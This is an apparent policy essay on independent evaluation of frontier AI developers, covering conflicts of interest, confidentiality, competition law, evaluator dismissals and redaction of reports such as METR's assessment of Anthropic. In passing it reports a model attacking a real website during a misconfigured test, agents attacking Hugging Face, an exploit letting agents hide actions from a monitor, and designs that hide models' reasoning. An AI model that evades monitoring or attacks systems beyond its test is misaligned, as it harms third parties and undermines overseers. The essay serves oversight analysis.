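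The example is exaggerated, but the job offer is realistic given how well the AI industry pays, and a rule against it would be simple to write. The gap on future access is more serious because no rule for evaluators can close it. To close it, the developer would have to give up some freedom, for instance by promising two rounds of work at the outset. A law could also require the developer to admit evaluators whom someone else has chosen.

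A conflict of interest is a reason to check an evaluator's work, but it doesn't prove the work wrong, and a common form for disclosure makes checking easier. Bak-Coleman therefore goes too far in concluding that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. However, the organisations that wrote the standard are also subject to it, much as American accountants once wrote the rules for their own reviews. Public rules may eventually replace AEF-1 in Europe. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought advice on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be.

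### Shares, past jobs and future jobs

Many people who can evaluate advanced models learned how at a company that builds them, and they may still own shares in it. Koivula and Tlaie note that employees of AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell their shares, so a former employee may hold them unwillingly.

If an evaluator held $2 million of the developer's shares and a harsh report lowered their price by 5%, the evaluator would lose $100,000. Few people could be sure of ignoring such a loss, so an evaluator with shares in the developer should work on another company's models. Shares in a competitor are also a problem, because their owner may profit from a harsh report.

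The usual remedy for conflicts of interest from past and future jobs is a *cooling-off period*, during which a person may not move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Since 2002, American law has barred a firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI could stop evaluators from taking a job at a developer for a year after they assess it, and stop former employees from assessing a developer for two years after they leave. A permanent ban would be excessive because it would exclude METR's founder, Beth Barnes, from any assessment of OpenAI, where she used to work.

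Developers also screen the evaluators' staff. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can check for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds, since a spy or a rival's employee could do great harm inside the company. But a developer could use vague security concerns to reject a known critic. Transluce's right of appeal offers some protection. Requiring the developer to give a written reason for each rejection and allowing the evaluator to publish the number of people rejected would add more.

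### Too few evaluators to choose from

Each of these rules shrinks an already small pool of evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". Suppose eight organisations can examine how a developer trains its models. If three employ people with shares in that developer, two do business with it and one already works inside a rival, only two are left, which is too few for random selection to achieve much.

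A proposal from the developers could make this worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not carry out its plan to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each evaluator would also depend more on a single developer, which the rules on independence are supposed to prevent. A ban on individuals would do less harm, because METR could send different people to each company and keep them apart.

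Having more evaluators would help most, and money is beginning to attract them. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Large consulting firms can add people faster than any nonprofit, which is an argument in Accenture's favour. But the firms with the most spare staff often already do business with AI developers. Until more organisations without such ties exist, developers could use the large firms for routine tests of safeguards and leave METR, Apollo and Transluce free to judge whether a company's claims about its own safety are true.

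## Protecting secrets and obeying competition law when rivals cooperate

An evaluator that learns how a developer trains its models can leak that information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some safety information from the public because it could help malicious people or because it is commercially sensitive, as details of computing power and training are. The company instead shows this information to evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions. When the evaluator is a rival, the two companies must also obey competition law, which limits what competitors may tell each other and agree on.

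### What a developer puts at risk

| What the evaluator handles | What could go wrong | Usual contract term | What the term cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | A rival copies them | Separate teams and cooling-off periods | People remember what they saw |
| Unreleased models | Launch plans leak, or a thief gets a model without safeguards | Work on site, on the developer's devices | Someone describes the model from memory |
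| Customer data | The developer breaks privacy law or its promises to customers | Exclusion, or removal of names | The evaluator misses problems that appear only in real use |
| A model's outputs | A rival trains its own model on them | Purpose limit and deletion | The rival keeps the ideas |
| Test results | A rival uses them to plan its products | Ban on use in product work | The ban is hard to police |

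A *purpose limit* lists what the tester may do with the material and forbids everything else. It works best when the testing team is separate from its company's model developers, but this is hard to arrange between labs, because the people who know how to test a rival's model for deception often work on the same problem in their own company's models. The testing company could assign a few researchers to the test, keep them off product work for some months, and let them pass on only findings that both companies have approved.

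In the agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026, each would have promised not to keep the other's data. But if the tester deletes its transcripts, nobody can recheck a disputed result. The developer that owns the model, or a neutral third party, could keep a sealed copy of the transcripts.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for embedded evaluators, including a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Reuters reported in October that the companies had also discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work. An observer may stop someone from photographing a screen, but also learns what the evaluators suspect and whom they talk to. Logging what the evaluators open, without monitoring their conversations, would be better.

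Anthropic withholds legally privileged material from METR, which is understandable because under American law a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders usually loses the right to keep that advice out of court. But withholding it could leave a serious gap when lawyers run the inquiry into an incident. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face and 79 other incidents, by the state attorney general's count. An evaluation contract should therefore guarantee access to the original logs and transcripts, which do not become privileged just because a lawyer has read them.

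### When the secret is also the evidence

Some secrets matter for safety, so a developer cannot protect them completely without weakening the evaluation. During METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI vice president Mia Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

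Model architecture, which Anthropic normally keeps from METR, is the hardest case. In summer 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning to look for deception needs to know how much of that reasoning is not written down.

The developer could tell the evaluator how complete the model's written reasoning is without handing over the design. For instance, it could state formally whether the model passes information between steps in a form that people can't read, and let the evaluator run experiments to check. If the evaluator still can't tell how complete the text is, it should not rely on the text to conclude that the model is honest.

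### Bans on training a competing model

Training one model on another's answers, called *distillation*, can be cheap. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model. Training a small open model from Meta on these examples made it much better at following instructions. A large set of safety tests could produce a similar number of answers, though many would be refusals.

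OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including training competing AI models", as quoted in Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI’s access to Claude models*. Anthropic's terms also forbid reverse engineering. A rival that tests a model without permission could therefore break the terms, depending on what it does with the results.

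In August 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI had tested each other's models, Anthropic enforced its terms by withdrawing OpenAI's general access to the Claude API. Sources told Wired that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on writing, coding and safety. OpenAI's staff had also used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5.

OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that testing other companies' systems was "industry standard" and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

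This exception is valuable but vague, because much of what OpenAI had reportedly done was benchmarking and safety evaluation, such as testing how Claude handled prompts about self-harm and defamation. If Claude handled one of them better than ChatGPT did, OpenAI could use that finding to make ChatGPT safer, which would also improve a competing product. A clearer exception would let a rival run safety tests, publish the results and fix similar faults in its own models, but would still forbid training on the tested model's answers or using that model to write product code.

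Anthropic also decides alone whether a test falls within the exception. It had earlier restricted access for Windsurf, a coding company, amid rumours that OpenAI would buy it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TechCrunch that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". That is a reasonable commercial decision, but a rival planning a critical test would want a contract guaranteeing access until the test ends.

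### Evaluators as a target for thieves

An evaluator that works with several developers holds confidential information about each of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers on a project can see an unreleased model's answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename. METR practises answering awkward questions with new staff, because even saying that it has no access to a particular model can reveal something by elimination. It also warns them about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

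METR's rules also limit what its staff can say about the companies. Staff can criticise a published safety policy, but METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer has a model close to having a certain ability, except in official communications. This hurts public debate, since METR's staff are among the few outsiders who might know whether such statements are true. But without such rules, developers would probably show METR less.

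In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security failures. In March, a researcher had put an experimental program on a personal cloud server, and a fault in the program left the server open to the internet. An attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first because its own tests often use a lot of computing and the developer had given it the credits for free.

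In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to leading models. Around the same time, a fault in its public transcript viewer made some unpublished data accessible in principle, including sensitive model outputs that should not have been in that database. METR found no sign that the attackers obtained those outputs. It has since separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired a head of security.

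Neither failure seems to have exposed a developer's most sensitive secrets, such as training methods and release dates, which METR stores under tighter controls. But in the second, misfiling a single batch of outputs undid the protection that those controls were meant to give. That is a good reason for an evaluator to keep each developer's data apart and to do the most sensitive work on the developer's own premises.

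### What rivals may agree on

American competition law, known as antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the effects of most others. European Union law bans agreements that restrict competition but allows some whose benefits outweigh the harm. In both systems, what the companies agree to do matters more than whether they call it safety work.

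| What rivals might do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share a test for hidden sabotage | Low, especially if they publish it |
| Tell a competitor about a fault in its model | Low |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Moderate, because testers may learn launch plans |
| Agree on release dates, or to delay a type of model | High |
| Agree not to supply a company or hire an evaluator | High |

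In 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had broken competition law by agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as a standard opening for filling the tank with cleaning fluid. By the same logic, AI developers could probably agree on how to measure sabotage, but not to limit what each of them does about it.

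An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that an antitrust defence cannot rest on the claim that competition itself is bad. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down because their race is dangerous would face much the same objection.

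A narrower agreement might be easier to defend under competition law. By August 2026 Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and some colleagues had proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. The companies could still compete on everything else, but they could not offer a kind of product that customers might want. A law requiring readable reasoning would be safer for the companies, because they would be following the law rather than an agreement with their competitors.

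Musk's proposal that rivals review each other's models before release would let each company learn when its competitors planned to launch, even if reviewers could only give opinions. If reviewers could also delay a launch, they would control part of a competitor's business. Instead, a government institute could collect the rivals' tests, run them itself and pass on only the safety findings.

The ban on joint refusals doesn't usually stop a company from choosing its own customers, although dominant companies have less freedom, particularly in Europe. Anthropic acted alone when it cut off OpenAI's access. If it had agreed with Google that both would do so, they could have faced a boycott claim. Similarly, one developer can ask in its own contract that evaluators not work inside two companies at once, but several developers that adopt this rule together could be accused of restricting the market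 for evaluators.

### Exemptions and the Frontier Model Forum

No general antitrust exemption for AI safety work existed when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but American companies can use older laws. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research project face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they lose a private antitrust suit. Courts must also weigh the project's benefits. The act covers testing engineering techniques and exchanging research results, but not price agreements or unnecessary exchanges of commercial data. A 2015 law exempted sharing information about cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

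In December 2024 the two US federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. Companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, though a favourable answer does not stop a private lawsuit. The European Commission has guidelines from 2023 and can write informal letters about new questions, as it did in July 2025 for port operators that wanted to cooperate on buying electric equipment. AI rivals could sensibly ask for such a letter about a testing agreement.

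The main standing arrangement between the developers is a more modest agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, announced that all its members had signed it. If Anthropic found, for example, that putting a forbidden request in the past tense defeated its safeguards, it could warn the other members under the agreement, since their models might have the same weakness.

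The agreement suits competition law because it covers only safety and security and sets no prices or release dates. It cannot replace testing, though, because members can share only what they have already found. It also does little to reassure the public, who do not see the warnings and so cannot tell how many there are or whether anyone acts on them.

### Legal protection for evaluators

A contract gives an evaluator permission to test a model, but it can expose the evaluator to a lawsuit if it reveals more than the contract allows. American trade secret law protects people, including contractors, who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A dangerous model may not violate any law, however, so reporting one may not be protected. The protection also doesn't cover telling a journalist or publishing a report.

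Researchers without a contract have less legal protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But a company can still sue or close a researcher's account, and a test for flattery or deception may not count as security research. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked developers for two "safe harbours": a promise not to sue good-faith testers who follow agreed rules, and a promise not to suspend their accounts. METR's May incident shows the benefit of welcoming these researchers. An independent researcher found the fault in METR's transcript viewer, and METR paid a reward for the report.

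Whistleblower laws mostly cover a company's own staff. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It may not protect an employee who takes the same concern to METR. In their open letter of September, the evaluators asked for protection from retaliation. A contract could provide some, for example by barring a developer from ending an evaluator's access because of an unwelcome finding, and by letting the developer's employees answer the evaluator's questions without risking their jobs.

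### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with that investigation.

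On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the report. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

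OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

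According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He objected that "talking to METR was my job", and he believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for speaking too much with outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and she says she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

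All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. The company had good reason to investigate a leak about a new design, and disappearing messages make it harder to find out what someone shared. But Korbak had been assigned to work with METR, and Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt. An employee in either position could easily misjudge which conversations were allowed.

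In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he gave outside researchers a document on safety and security. He says he had removed the sensitive parts and that sharing such documents was normal. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028. He says OpenAI also told him that a security memo he had sent to the board was a major reason for his dismissal.

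Whatever the truth about the latest dismissals, they may make employees less willing to help evaluators. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders. The researchers' letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with safety organisations "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. It signed its agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, so the researchers' fear that it would use their dismissal to end such partnerships has not come true. The approved lists of staff in those agreements make the rules clearer but also reduce the number of conversations.

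A company could protect its secrets and its staff by giving employees an approved messaging channel that keeps records, a written list of subjects that need permission, and someone who can answer questions about unclear cases the same day. If it later accuses someone of a breach, it should say in writing what they shared and which rule this broke.

### Who is responsible when a contractor's test goes wrong

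Evaluators can also harm people uninvolved in the test. Irregular, a contractor that tests models' cybersecurity skills, was one of the two outside testers in OpenAI's August 2026 post. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026), Irregular meant to isolate its test from the internet but misconfigured it. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one.

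Irregular was responsible for the faulty set-up and probably had the best chance to prevent the mistake. OpenAI shares some responsibility because it supplied a capable model with reduced safeguards and could have required proof that the test was isolated. OpenAI attributes the failure to the combination of the test's controls and the models' growing abilities, which is fair. But a developer usually knows before its contractors do how much more capable a new model is, so it should tell them when their old precautions are no longer enough.

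A contract for such tests should specify who checks the isolation before the first run, who watches the model and can stop it, who informs anyone it harms, and who pays for the damage. It should also require the contractor to carry insurance. These terms only divide the cost between the developer and the contractor. The website's owner never agreed to them and could still make a claim against either company.

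## Deciding who controls what is published

A contract between a developer and an evaluator also has to settle what the evaluator can publish. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. According to CNA, Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Some of those secrets are also evidence about a model's risks, so evaluators and developers argue over *redaction*, the removal of material from a report before publication.

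### Four ways to divide control

Under *developer approval*, an evaluator can publish only what the developer accepts. This makes most sense when the report could do harm. For example, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, because a careless paragraph in the review could help someone build such a weapon. Approval is also easy to agree on, so work can start while the two sides negotiate better terms. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report, so requiring approval does not necessarily prevent publication. But readers of an approved report cannot know whether the evaluator first wrote a harsher one.

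Under *redaction on listed grounds*, the developer may remove only the kinds of information named in the contract, such as customer data or training methods. The evaluator therefore knows before it starts what it can publish. How useful this is depends on how broad the listed grounds are. A right to remove all "non-public information", for example, covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns.

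Security is a strong reason for redaction. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer, they found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, Reuters reported. It would have been reckless to publish the details before OpenAI had fixed the problem. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason, because it benefits the company more than the public, but a developer whose training methods are published will show the next evaluator less.

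A third possibility is *redaction that the evaluator may dispute in public*. The developer still decides what to remove, but the evaluator can tell readers that material was removed and whether the developer had good reason. This discourages developers from removing too much and can also help those that were careful. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgment, since they cannot see the redacted passages.

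With *free publication*, the evaluator alone decides what to publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues for publishing evidence as well as verdicts (Cotra, 2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. If METR publishes its data, other researchers can find mistakes in them. But a developer is unlikely to open its training records to an evaluator who may publish them, so free publication suits tests of released models better than work inside a company.

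### How redaction can distort a report

The grounds for redaction matter more than the amount, as an invented example shows. An evaluator has 100 findings, 30 of them unfavourable to the developer. To protect real secrets, the developer removes one in five of the unfavourable findings and one in five of the favourable ones. The published report then contains 24 unfavourable findings and 56 favourable ones, so the unfavourable share is still 30%.

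If the developer also finds a pretext to remove half of the remaining unfavourable findings, the report contains 12 unfavourable and 56 favourable findings, and the unfavourable share falls to 18%.

It helps only a little if the evaluator says that the developer removed 32 findings. The missing findings could all be favourable, which would make the true share of unfavourable findings 12%, or all unfavourable, which would make it 44%. If the evaluator can add that 18 of the 32 were unfavourable, the reader can work out the true figure of 30% without seeing any confidential information.

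### The terms agreed in 2026

| Arrangement | Who decides to publish | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Anthropic has to approve | Whatever it does not approve | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | METR | Material in narrow categories defined in advance | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
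| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, August to October | METR | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | The two sides agreed on a broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

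Anthropic's second tier, between SecureBio's and METR's, has similar publication rights to the third.

Only some of these arrangements give developers a veto over publication, although Reuters' report on the negotiations might suggest that most do. Anthropic wrote that it cannot veto what METR publishes under the October arrangement, though it can require redactions, according to Infobae. METR says the companies that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year had no right to approve its publication. Transluce says it has editorial control over its own report. Anthropic's first tier and OpenAI's usual contracts for pre-release testing do give the developer a veto, as did some of METR's older agreements, which required METR to submit reports for approval.

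A developer without a veto can still keep unfavorable findings from the public by withdrawing. Companies that took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. If one had left because it disliked a draft, readers would never have learned that it took part. Transluce reduced this risk by announcing its pilot at OpenAI and the terms weeks before the work began, so people will notice if no report appears.

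According to Apollo, OpenAI may not redact one of Apollo's findings merely because it is unfavourable. This rule is meant to prevent the kind of distortion in the example above. However, almost any finding from inside a company includes something non-public, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality as its reason for redacting an embarrassing one. The rule will be more effective if someone other than OpenAI can decide whether the stated reason is the real one.

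Transluce has a partial answer to this problem. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over redactions to the committee. The committee can compare the full findings with the public version and object if the public version is misleading. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and the published terms don't require it to tell the public what it finds.

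The ban on results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. At least one of the models in Transluce's pilot is internal-only, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July included an unreleased model. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives people, it can tell the committee but not the public. OpenAI has a fair interest in keeping competitors from reading about its next model, but a delay would protect that interest almost as well. For instance, Transluce could be allowed to publish once the model is released or after six months, whichever comes first.

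A developer can bury a finding by delaying its publication, because few people pay attention to a report on a model that the developer has since replaced. In October METR proposed that developers commit to timely publication. A contract could give the developer two weeks to request redactions and then let the evaluator publish, with an exception for security holes the developer has not yet fixed.

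### When a developer will not confirm a fact

Evaluators learn some things through informal conversation. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. The evaluator may not be free to quote the engineer, and the engineer may be wrong, so the evaluator can ask the company for an *attestation*, a formal statement that the claim is true. OpenAI's assessors have this option.

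If the company attests to a fact, the evaluator can report it as the company's statement without publishing logs or naming an engineer. An attestation doesn't prove the fact, but a false one is a recorded lie by the company, which is more dangerous for its executives than a misleading remark by an employee. An attestation would have been useful when OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the holes they found that affected its production safeguards, which the two organisations said they had not verified.

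A company may refuse because the fact is false, or because it is true but secret or embarrassing. The evaluator usually cannot tell which, so it should not treat a refusal as an admission. It should check whether its conclusion holds both if the fact is true and if it is false. In the example, the evaluator would ask whether it would still call the monitoring adequate if the system had been off that weekend. If not, it should withhold the conclusion or say that it depends on an unconfirmed fact.

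Financial auditors face the same problem when a client's managers will not sign the letters that confirm their statements. The auditor then normally declines to give an opinion or resigns. AI evaluators could adopt a milder rule and publish every refusal by a developer to confirm information, if the refusal affects a conclusion. Without such a rule, if a contract lets evaluators use only facts the developer has confirmed, the developer could keep a fact out of the report by not confirming it, and readers would not know that anything was missing.

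### METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best test so far of how redaction affects a report is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

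#### What METR did

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over that period, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received. It includes:

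- test scores for internal models
- figures on computing power and on the efficiency of training methods
- staff numbers, and which staff were responsible for which progress
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them
- about 15 interviews with important staff, on an agreed range of topics that left out the most sensitive

Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, met its staff often and commented on the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

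METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than its competitors' are.

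#### What METR concluded

METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most METR staff on the project shared this view, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within the team.

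METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration but calls that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

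Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and because making an employee faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if staff work takes up half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the rest, making the staff work 12 times faster without shortening the wait reduces the total time to 54% of what it was, so the project goes less than twice as fast.

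METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident about this. It may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check and Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the effect of AI taking over more of the research.

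#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal.

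Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy on scaling, gave more detail in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that telling others exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, said that Anthropic was still weighing the drawbacks, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

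This is a good reason to hide a training method that works, but a weaker reason to hide overall estimates, because a rival learns little from being told that a certain kind of efficiency has doubled unless it is also told how. ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

There is little sign that Anthropic used its redactions to hide bad news. It let METR criticise its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version described a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97,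 and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public wording was true if the factor was 1.97, but it was misleading, and only someone with both versions could have noticed. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

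Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. News that its models are improving twice as fast may please investors but alarm regulators, so it is hard to say whether a self-interested redaction would have made the improvement look faster or slower.

The November report also does not show how the October terms will work. McCandlish wrote that the assessment began well before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and was separate from it. Under the October terms, Anthropic can redact only material in categories defined in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks each redaction was justified. That should help, but if the categories include training methods and computing power, Anthropic could probably still remove much of the same evidence.

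The case also shows how a ban on publishing results about internal models could keep a higher estimate from the public. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR presumably could not have published that figure under Transluce's terms at OpenAI.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A less dramatic option would be for a government institute to read the full 100 pages and state publicly whether the short version is a fair summary. The institute would not have to reveal anything from the full version, and readers would no longer depend on METR alone.

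### Telling readers what is missing

A short statement about redactions can mislead readers if they take it for approval. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. METR added that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Without that sentence, readers might have assumed that METR had no objection.

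The same review was an updated version, which METR wrote because Anthropic planned to change its report in response to METR's criticism. In May, METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original, so that readers could see what Anthropic had first got wrong. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to the evidence Anthropic presented. Other evaluators should also report both what they believe after seeing everything and how much of that belief the published evidence can support, because readers need to know both.

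A disclosure along the following lines would cover the main gaps. The evaluator and the numbers are invented.

> We conclude with moderate confidence that the developer's monitoring would probably catch an agent that tried to copy itself. Someone who saw only the evidence published here should have low confidence. The developer removed 12 of the 40 pieces of evidence in our full report, nine about the design of the monitor and three about computing power. Seven of the 12 made the monitoring look worse, three made it look better, and two could be read either way. We think ten of the removals were justified. We asked for the monitoring records from March and did not receive them, and the developer declined to attest that the monitor ran without interruption that month, so our conclusion does not cover March. The developer's board and the national AI institute have the full report.

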